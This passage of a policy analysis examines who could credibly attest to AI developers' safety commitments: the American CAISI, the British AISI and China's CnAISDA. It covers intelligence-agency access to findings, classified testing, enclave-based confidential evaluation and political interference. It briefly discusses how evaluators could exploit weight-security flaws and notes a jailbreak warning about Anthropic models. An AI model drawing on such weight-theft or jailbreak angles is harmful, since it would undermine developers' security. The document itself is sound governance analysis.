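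The evaluator tells the rest of the team that evening. If the agreement follows the American pattern, the team may include someone from another agency, and the NSA could learn of the flaw before anyone has written a report. The finding then goes to CAISSI's cyber specialists, who have to judge how serious it is. NIST advertised one such job as mapping "offensive tradecraft-from vulnerability research to exploit development" to the methods of real adversaries. The knowledge that helps these specialists measure what AI models can do in an attack would also help someone use the password.

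The report may then go through TRAINS to the security agencies, and from there or from CAISSI to BIS and London. Each recipient could have a legitimate reason to read it. An intelligence agency could copy the weights, watch the company's next training run or keep the password for use in a crisis. A criminal or a third government could get the same information by breaking into any office that holds the report.

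The American Trade Secrets Act offers some protection by making it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. This would deter an evaluator from selling the finding to an American competitor, but it is weak protection if a superior orders the evaluator to share the finding with another agency, because that order may supply the legal authority. Britain's Official Secrets Act is similarly limited. It punishes officials who leak certain government secrets but does not stop the government from using what it has learned about a foreign company.

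The US government also has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose newly discovered software flaws. Officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of telling the maker against the benefit of keeping the flaw for intelligence work. The process generally favours disclosure but allows the government to keep some flaws secret. It may not cover one company's carelessly configured backup account. GCHQ runs a comparable process in Britain.

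A contract could go further and oblige CAISI to tell the developer first, keep the details inside a named team and exclude anybody from an intelligence agency. NIST lists confidential sharing of results to improve safeguards among the terms of its existing memorandums. Such a contract would be difficult to enforce, because the Chinese company would have to prove that somebody had passed on the password, and the proof would probably be classified. The company could not rely on the personal word of CAISI's director either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed a director in April 2026, four days into the job.

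The flaw also undermines the conclusion from the earlier example that a clean finding from a hostile rival institute is strong evidence because the institute has no wish to clear its competitor. When the flaw is in weight security, the institute's government might want a clean finding because it would leave the flaw unrepaired. Suppose that in 30% of the cases where the institute would otherwise report the flaw, its government tells it to keep quiet and sign. The probability of a clean finding when the developer broke its commitment then rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.2, and a clean finding raises a relying party's confidence from 70% to only 74%, instead of 95%. The American government would know the truth, but an American developer or a third country that relied on the attestation would not.

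Fixing the flaw quickly would limit the damage. If CAISSI had to report it within an hour, the developer could close the account that night and make the password useless. The evaluator would still know the network's layout and where the company stores its backups, which the company cannot change as quickly. A British evaluator could pass the same details to the NCSC, and an American company that admitted a Chinese inspector would have to consider the same risk from China's security services.

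### The case for cleared inspectors

Inspectors with security clearance can also benefit a developer. A biologist who knows which steps real weapons programmes have failed at can judge whether a model's answer would help someone get past them. Much of that knowledge is classified, and a civilian expert without it might pass a dangerous model or raise an alarm over textbook chemistry. The national laboratories in TRAINS have comparable knowledge of nuclear weapons.

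Vetting also protects the developer. Investigators look for debts, hidden foreign ties and other weaknesses that a thief could exploit. Cleared staff have secure rooms and computers, and they can go to prison if they leak classified material. A small private auditor would struggle to match these safeguards. A government team may be the safer choice for a developer that mainly fears criminals or a third country's spies. Britain has already used security-cleared evaluators to examine equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

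Closeness to the security agencies has not prevented UK AISI from doing useful work for developers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It attributes part of UK AISI's influence to partners such as the NCSC, though UK AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies testing with a friendly government, their experience shows that an institute close to the security agencies can be competent and discreet towards an ally's developers, but it is weak evidence of how the institute would treat a Chinese developer.

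Arms control is a better comparison because it involves rivals. The American and Soviet inspectors who visited each other's missile bases worked for their own governments, and both sides expected them to report home. The treaties made this tolerable by limiting what the inspectors could see. They could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build a warhead. An inspection of model-weight security is harder to limit in this way. An inspector cannot judge whether a thief could reach the weights without learning how a thief might try, and a successful thief would have the whole model.

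The objection that evaluators work for a government is weaker for claims about a model's abilities than for claims about the developer's security. Testing whether a model stays below a threshold reveals abilities that customers will discover anyway after its release. But an evaluator who inspects the company's defences learns details that stay useful to an intelligence service for as long as the company keeps those defences.

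### Findings that nobody outside can check

Classified knowledge improves a test but makes its result harder to use. Suppose CAISSI uses a test based on classified research and reports that a Chinese model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. Publishing the questions could help somebody build the weapon, so CAISSI has a good reason, unrelated to rivalry, to withhold them. But without the questions, the Chinese developer cannot show that the evaluators misread an answer, and a third government cannot repeat the test, so both have to decide whether to trust CAISSI.

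Clean findings have the same weakness. If CAISI cleared an American model after a classified test, Beijing could not tell whether the test was demanding or trivial. An institute that publishes its methods risks embarrassment if someone repeats the work and gets a different result. Secrecy removes most of that risk, so the relying party has less reason to believe the institute.

Washington could let cleared British officials see the evidence, but their agreement would carry little weight in Beijing. CAISI could also publish a hash of the evidence file and release the file years later. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had altered it, but the evidence might have been poor from the start, and the relying party has to decide now.

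An institute can reduce the problem by basing its attestation on an unclassified test that both sides can repeat, and giving any classified result only to its own government. However, the unclassified test may miss exactly the dangers that the cleared experts know about. This gap may be tolerable in cyber evaluations, since many realistic hacking tasks are public or easy to build, but it would probably be greater in biology.

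### Evaluation that keeps data confidential

Technical methods can keep some of the information from the evaluator, so that the developer does not have to rely on the evaluator's discretion to protect it. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit that took part in UK AISI's earlier trial with Anthropic. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), they will use OpenMined's software, PySyft, to study ways to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential, for reasons that include intellectual property and national security. The agreement does not commit CAISI to use the method on any developer's model.

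OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The auditing organisation AVERI, and then Singapore's AI safety institute, tested it with unpublished questions. PySyft managed the submission and approval of each side's material, and the test ran in enclaves, which are sealed parts of the chips. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the questions or the answers. The 2024 trial between UK AISI and Anthropic had used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset.

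This is a real advance in checking one of the five claims, that a model stays below a capability threshold. A rival institute could test an unreleased model without being able to steal it, and the developer could not train the model to pass because the questions would stay secret. But the enclaves in the trial ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chipmaker and hardware controlled by the company they were testing. Singapore may accept that, but American and Chinese officials would each suspect the other country's equipment.

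The evaluator also still sees the model's answers, which it needs to score the test, and a rival could use them to judge the developer's next product. The developer cannot read the questions, so it would have difficulty noticing if the evaluator went beyond the agreed subject, for example by collecting thousands of answers to train another model. The two sides could limit the number of questions or let the enclave release only a score. Releasing only a score would protect the developer better, but the evaluator could not then investigate a suspicious result.

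The method offers almost no protection for the password in the backup account. The evaluator was there to discover how somebody might reach the weights, and an enclave cannot hide from inspectors what they have come to examine. It also cannot reveal an incident that the developer left out of its files or a model that the developer never submitted.

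## Who can direct, silence or overrule an institute

Even if the evaluators keep every secret, a politician may be able to stop them from publishing their findings or replace the person who has to sign them. A relying party can ask in advance who appoints and dismisses the institute's head, who sets its budget, who decides what it publishes, and whether a law protects any of these arrangements. Such a law may not prevent interference, but it usually makes it slower and easier to notice.

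CAISI has very little protection of this kind. No statute lists its duties, according to Transformer. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the institute's name and duties by announcement in June 2025. He or a successor could change them again the same way.

### The American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House asked him to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had only just realised he came from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. In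 the milder version in Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department chose somebody else. Neither version mentions any fault in his scientific work. If a director can lose the job over a former employer, the next one has reason to wonder whether an unwelcome finding could also lead to removal.

Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over CAISI. The notice of CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. White House officials had ordered its removal, according to Hindustan Times. The testing apparently continued, since CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* still listed Microsoft and xAI among CAISI's partners in July.

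On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Writing to two White House officials, Republican senator Budd (2026) noted that the order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. About a week later, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Hindustan Times reports that some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

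Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but the public evidence that it ousted Fall is much weaker than the evidence for Burns. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the post was still vacant on 8 November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

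In October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former government officials told Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Then, in the third week of November, Cairncross lost his job after technology outages disrupted air travel and banking, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). His temporary replacement, Kirsten Davies, came from the Defense Department. A Chinese developer that had opened negotiations with CAISI in April would have dealt with three directors by the end of the year, and one of the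 centre's two White House supervisors might now be a Pentagon official.

### What the publication halt covered

Reports of the June halt conflict with NIST's own website. NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 17 July, more than a month after the instruction to stop. The assessment is sometimes dated 8 July, which is probably when CAISI finished the work. Tabbit (2026), a website with notes on AI benchmarks, gives 8 July for completion and 17 July for publication, though it could not recheck the original. The assessment itself, CAISI (2026), includes a stock-market value from 17 July, so this version cannot have been published before then. NIST also published a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July. Khanna (2026) quotes it in the same letter that asks why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports.

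The halt was therefore real but incomplete. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or they may have lifted the halt in July without announcing it. An exemption fits the record better, because both July assessments concern Chinese models and in November the Associated Press still described the reports as stopped. NIST's list of the centre's releases up to May shows a similar pattern. The only reports on American models in that list are joint tests with UK AISI, from when the centre was the US AI Safety Institute. The assessments it released as CAISI are of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

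CAISI may have stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, although Trump's own AI Action Plan had asked for such evaluations. Khanna complained about this, relying on press reports. Washington was negotiating with Beijing that summer, but there is no evidence that the talks were the reason.

However, the centre still publishes some work, so Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping. In the autumn it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents in which AI agents act without instruction, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that somebody gains by using a model. An attestation names a developer,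 so it could embarrass a particular company in a way that advice on methods does not, and is closer to the kind of document that officials did stop. Officials have also kept some of the rules private. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

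After a partial halt, a relying party cannot be sure what a missing report means. Suppose an institute examines 1,000 cases, in which 700 developers kept their commitment and 300 broke it, and reaches the right conclusion every time. If officials block only the adverse findings, every missing report means a breach, and outsiders will soon work this out. If officials also withhold half of the favorable findings, the missing reports cover 350 developers that kept their commitment and 300 that broke it. A relying party that was 70% confident in a developer would then drop only to 54% on seeing no report. If officials withhold everything, a missing report gives no information and confidence stays at 70%. A general pause "while an order takes effect" would therefore hide adverse findings better than a ban on publishing them, whether or not officials in Washington intended that.

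### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Officials can also bypass an institute. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards for wider use, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Bessent to warn that people could jailbreak the models, or get round their safeguards with carefully written prompts. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic ordering it to suspend exports of both models and to prevent foreign nationals from using them, as Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic then took both models offline for everyone.

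In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, while an administration official said the company had known about the weakness and released the model anyway. The article adds that the White House had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, because Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

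CAISI was peripheral to these events. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer, but the results had little influence. The officials who weighed in were Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and three White House aides. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI, later joined the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in pressing Commerce to reopen access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Bessent and Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Transformer reports that CAISI was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

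A government may have good reason to act within a day on a security warning, and no test can settle by itself whether to restrict a model. But the episode suggests that an institute's finding may not determine what its government does. Suppose CAISSI attested that a Chinese developer had kept its commitment, and Washington showed restraint in return. A competitor's phone call to a cabinet secretary might end that restraint, even though CAISSI had not changed its finding.

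### How a developer's own government can shut out foreign evaluators

On its face, Lutnick's ban on foreign nationals also covered British evaluators, but it is unclear whether Washington made an exception for them. A short interruption would do little harm to a finding about a model's abilities on a given day, but more to an attestation about safeguards, which holds only while somebody monitors the live system. A multinational team would have lost its foreign members overnight, and perhaps also its claim to speak for more than one country.

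*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that Cairncross's office asked both companies in September to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, apparently before UK AISI had examined them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. If so, UK AISI can still test models after the American authorities have, but a test that comes after release is too late for a promise to release nothing dangerous.

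Neither intervention required control over UK AISI. The four checks cover an institute's exposure to its own government, but the developer's government can also block the institute's access. If Washington will do this to a close ally, a Chinese evaluator in San Francisco could expect worse, and Beijing could do the same to an American evaluator in China. Both the developer and its government would have to promise continued access, and even then the government might break its promise in the next emergency.

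### Ministers and the British institute

UK AISI has no statutory basis either. It is part of a government department, with no separate legal identity, and Transformer notes that the institute lacks direct regulatory powers. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said the government would make it an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers. Instead, the government moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

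Ministers decide what the institute works on, as Kyle did in 2025, but they have less formal control over its director, who is a civil servant. A 2010 Act requires the government to appoint civil servants on merit after open competition, although it can make temporary appointments without one. Adam Beaumont, the GCHQ official, was interim director for most of a year. Senior officials normally decide dismissals, but a determined minister can still force an official out. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng removed the Treasury's most senior official, Tom Scholar, within days of becoming chancellor.

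UK AISI publishes some of its results, but no law requires it to publish any. Its first set, in May 2024, covered five models under the names of colours, so readers could not tell which company had made each one. Anonymous results like these would be useless for attestation. UK AISI has since published assessments of named models, such as Kimi K3. Developers publish some of its other findings in the documents that accompany their models. A minister would struggle to suppress a result that a company in California had already published, but the company chooses which results to publish.

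There is no public sign that a minister has dismissed UK AISI's head over a finding or blocked one of its reports. This is a real difference from CAISI, but the public record may overstate it. Much of what outsiders know about CAISI comes from American officials leaking against one another and from angry letters by members of Congress, whereas a quiet instruction inside a British department might never become public.

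The closest British parallel is the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. As a charity, it is formally independent of government, unlike UK AISI. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to its chair asking it to concentrate on defence and national security. He suggested that it might need new leadership and warned that the government could review its long-term funding. Its chief executive announced her departure in September. She had also faced complaints from staff, so Kyle's letter may not have been decisive. Still, the case suggests that legal separation gives limited protection to a body that depends on a minister for its funding.

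### Budgets

The sources compare the two institutes' budgets slightly differently.

| Institute | Annual budget | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, regular allocation | $10 million | 2026 | Associated Press |
| CAISI, including half of a two-year loan of $10 million | About $15 million | 2026 | Transformer |
| UK AISI | About eight times $10 million, or $80 million | 2026 | Associated Press |
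| UK AISI | Almost six times $15 million, or a little under $90 million | 2026 | Transformer |

The American loan explains most of the disagreement. Congress sets CAISSI's regular allocation, which gives the institute some protection from the White House. But a third of its money this year is a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the executive branch runs. UK AISI has a larger budget but no separate claim on it, because Parliament votes money to whole departments and ministers divide it.

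In June OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI may value competent testers, or prefer CAISI to the NSA. But a relying party in Beijing would notice an American developer lobbying for the institute that tests it, and might expect the institute to be lenient in return.

### The defence of closeness

According to the Associated Press, some people argue that bringing CAISI closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The June restrictions support this argument, because CAISI had the test results but others made the decision. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, from PYMNTS, reports that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. A White House official gave The Information a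 similar reason for the October move, saying poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to the decisions.

Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in Transformer's view the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. An institute with senior allies in government can get a foreign developer's complaint heard, or persuade other agencies to respect a confidentiality agreement.

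Beijing might take an attestor's statement more seriously if it knew the president backed it, particularly if the statement included a promise about what Washington would do next. But presidential backing cannot make a finding more accurate, and it may make a clean finding harder to believe. An attestor's access to power also depends on particular people. Cairncross lost his post about five weeks after the report that CAISSI officials would answer to him.

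### What a statute could protect

Two bills in Congress would give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee marked up the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June. According to Transformer, it would write CAISI's present role into statute, raise its funding to the $20 million ceiling set by House appropriators, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more powers. The draft Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, although Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The centre would move out of NIST but stay within Commerce, and it would license private organisations to audit developers. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

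Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Most Democrats disliked the draft act's provision overriding state AI laws, and its drafters have tried to pass parts of it separately. Bills not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats won control of both chambers in November.

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from rewriting the centre's duties in a press release, and a president from abolishing it without Congress. That would reassure an American developer planning several years of tests. But Transformer's account of the bills mentions no fixed term for the director, no limit on dismissal and no duty to publish, and the lack of these protections mattered in 2026. Congress might also have trouble protecting a director from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped presidents from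 dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, though the ruling might not extend to an institute that only tests and reports, which has far less power than that bureau.

The same statute might not help a Chinese developer, and could even hurt it. If Congress codified the centre's present duties, the centre would be legally required to search for backdoors in "adversary" systems, and a friendlier administration could not quietly drop that work. The centre's defenders in Congress also write with American interests in mind. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again partly because its work helps businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms", and Khanna wanted more published about Chinese propaganda. Either would probably protest if the White House suppressed an adverse finding about a Chinese company, but they seem less likely to protest if it suppressed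 a favourable one.

A publication deadline would do more for a foreign reader. If the law required the centre to publish every attestation, clean or adverse, within 30 days of finishing the inspection, a developer in Hangzhou would struggle to enforce that in an American court, but it could see on the thirty-first day that a statement was missing. Officials could no longer hide one unwelcome finding among many delayed ones without openly breaking the law. But Congress would almost certainly exempt classified findings, and a White House that wanted to keep a result quiet could then classify it.

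## Who could sign for China

A relying party knows which office would sign for the US or the UK, but for China it would first have to find one. Lee and Hedlin observe in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary, that China still has no specialised central body for AI safety comparable to CAISSI. CnAISDA is the obvious candidate. Its members have the skill to test models, but the power to make a developer open its files belongs to government departments outside it.

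### What CnAISDA is

Eight institutions founded the association. Six are academic or research bodies: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, CAICT and CCID, are under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT is the ministry's telecommunications academy, and CCID is a centre that promotes industrial development. Most of the eight appear in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier IAPS survey of government-linked Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British institutes.

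The association debuted at a side event of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 with an initiative of six proposals, reproduced in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The initiative calls for warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, expert panels to identify risks, shared safety research and help for developing countries. None of the proposals would have the association check whether a developer had kept a promise. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, gives the association's more recent plans, which are to advance research on evaluation, promote safety standards and represent China in exchanges with institutes abroad.

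Its legal status is unclear. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found no clear indication that it was a formal government office, though the state supervises all its members. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) calls it "semi-governmental". Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced its launch, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which department provided the support. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body.

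In June 2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its English name has varied. The organisers' report of the launch, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), puts "development" before "safety", as the Chinese name does, and Fu called the association a "network", which is the literal translation.

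These oddities matter much more in a signatory than in a discussion group. If a CnAISDA attestation turned out to be false, a foreign government would not know whether to complain to Tsinghua, the member that ran the test or a ministry, and each could reasonably say that it had not signed the attestation.

According to Singer and colleagues, the association doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. This still seemed to be the case in July 2026, when the association brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants to a closed workshop in Shanghai. Speakers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory presented their own teams' evaluation work. One subject for discussion was the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, which suggests that the association had not settled its own role seventeen months after its launch.

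### The bodies that can test

CAICT has probably the most regular testing programme. It launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and has kept adding to it. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the ChinAI newsletter, lists tests of programming models, AI agents and AI smartphones, and one that rates how much coding an AI system can do on its own. A year earlier, the newsletter compared three Chinese evaluation programmes and judged CAICT's the clear standout for regular updates.

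The Shanghai laboratory evaluates models for severe risks and has developed what it calls a Safety Capability Maturity Model. At Tsinghua, a team under Turing Award winner Andrew Yao is working on automating the evaluation of advanced models. BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Singer and colleagues report that some Chinese tests, such as those of whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, resemble foreign ones, but they warn that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear.

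Two capable organisations are not among the founders. Beijing-AISI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, answers to the city's economy and information technology bureau and appears to evaluate Chinese models. Its director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Institute of Automation, which is a member. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, has drawn up a release framework with the developer Z.ai. As Lee and Hedlin describe it, the developer can publish a "green" model in full. It releases a "yellow" model in stages, shares it only with vetted researchers, or keeps it on its own servers while evaluating the weights. It withholds a "red" model until a review is complete. An attestor could check a promise in this form if someone other than Z.ai chose the colour.

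### The bodies that can compel

None of these testers can make a company hand over a model. Lee and Hedlin write that many of China's most experienced specialists work in research institutes with no authority to compel access to a company's most advanced models, inspect its internal records or order changes. That authority is divided among MIIT, the NDRC, the science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and other agencies, some of which lack the technical skill.

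| Body | Answers to | Testing | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Unclear | None of its own in 2025 | None known |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State supervision | Severe risks | None known |
| CAICT | MIIT | Regular safety benchmark | Only through the ministry |
| Beijing-AISI | Beijing city government | Apparently tests Chinese models | None known |
| Concordia AI | Its own management | Helps to design risk frameworks | None |
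| CAC | Central leadership | Security reviews before launch | Can hold up a public launch |
| NDRC | State Council, China's cabinet | None known | Planning and investment policy |

The CAC has the most direct hold over developers. China requires AI services offered to the public to pass a government security review and register before launch (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, these reviews focus on politically sensitive output, so the regulator may know how a chatbot answers questions about Taiwan but have little idea whether it could help someone attack a power grid. The review would also miss models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones that worry a foreign rival most.

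This may be changing. Lee and Hedlin report that the CAC and the NDRC have sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. They also say the CAC has introduced new requirements for testing safety, tracing models and protecting against loss of control. If they mean the governance framework that the CAC published in September 2026, "requirements" is too strong, because Martin describes that framework as guidance, not law.

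Separating skill from authority can leave many breaches undiscovered. Suppose a technical institute would recognise 90% of breaches from the evidence, but the developer shows it only 40% of that evidence. A regulator can get 90% of the evidence but would recognise only 40% of the breaches in it. Either would discover 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of breaches alone, while together they would discover 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If both report honestly and never accuse an innocent developer, a clean finding from either one would raise a relying party's confidence in the developer from 70% to 78%, and a joint clean finding would raise it to 92%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that China could improve its attestations more by joining two existing offices than by making either better at what it already does.

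CAICT comes closest to having both, since it has testers and its parent ministry, MIIT, can put pressure on companies. But MIIT also exists to help Chinese industry grow. It guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments. If CAICT attested that DeepSeek had kept those commitments, MIIT would be overseeing the inspector while also guiding the alliance through which DeepSeek made them. CAICT would then resemble the lenient home institute, whose clean findings are weak evidence. CAISI has a similar conflict of interest, since its parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American companies.

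A statement signed by both the CAC and CAICT would be worth more than one from CnAISDA, because the CAC could have obtained the evidence and CAICT could have understood it. Lee and Hedlin recommend a similar division of labour for reporting incidents, with the CAC setting expectations and technical bodies developing and validating the tests. They would leave technology transfer and exports to the commerce ministry, so a foreign inspector who wanted to take evidence out of China might need that ministry's consent as well.

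### Security duties and the minister's article

CAISI's duties to work with the intelligence agencies are specific to that centre, whereas China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 places a general duty on organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Even a university laboratory without a security mission therefore has no clear legal ground to refuse. CCID, a member of CnAISDA, also offers testing services to the defence industry and helps to convert products from joint military and civilian research.

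The abandoned backup account from the earlier example would be at least as dangerous if an evaluator from CAICT found it at an American developer. CAICT's parent ministry, MIIT, already collects software flaws. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the ministry within two days. The rules may not cover one company's badly configured account, but an American developer could not count on CAICT to avoid sharing the finding within the ministry.

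Vetting is harder to compare because the association has no staff to vet and would borrow evaluators from its members. Chinese law requires employers to screen people in posts that handle state secrets and to control their travel abroad, but a foreign developer could not tell from the association's letterhead whether any of the visiting evaluators held such a post. CAISSI and UK AISI at least publish the clearance that many of their jobs require.

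An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is the clearest recent evidence of how the Chinese security services see the subject. Chen heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, and his article appeared in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026, the week before the planned talks with Washington. He lists six risks from AI. The first is to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", because he says hostile forces could use AI to fabricate rumours cheaply and in bulk. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. As Martin notes, Chen does not allege that anybody has used either model against China, and he leaves out China's own hacking.

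Western governments have given similar warnings about what such models could do to computer networks, so the warning isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. In *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI*, Dima (2026) reports that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, takes it to mean that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees it as a call for Beijing to move faster in using AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself. Chan's interpretation is more troubling for an American developer, because a security service that wants to find vulnerabilities faster would want Mythos without its safeguards, and inspecting the model for dangerous capabilities is one way to get closer to that version.

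Chen also warns that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. He was writing about AI tools, not inspectors, but a Chinese developer that wanted to show CAISI its training records would have to persuade officials who share his concern.

### Party direction and unwelcome findings

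China's political leaders can influence an institute without dismissing its director. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which Singer and colleagues write keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. Chen, who is both minister and secretary of his ministry's Party committee, opens his article with Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing AI (translated in Cowhig (2026), *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen also wants the state to treat AI as a strategic industry. An official who takes those instructions seriously would hesitate to publish a finding that a leading Chinese developer had broken a commitment to the Americans.

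Chinese experts have some room to speak about AI risks. Yao told a large Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about advanced AI, and he remains at the centre of the network. Xue Lan, the head of Tsinghua's governance institute, has signed international warnings about losing control of AI. But an adverse finding about DeepSeek might embarrass the company and contradict a minister, which warnings about AI in general do not. If officials suppressed such a finding, outsiders probably wouldn't hear of it, because China has few equivalents of the leaks and congressional letters that exposed the pressure on CAISI.

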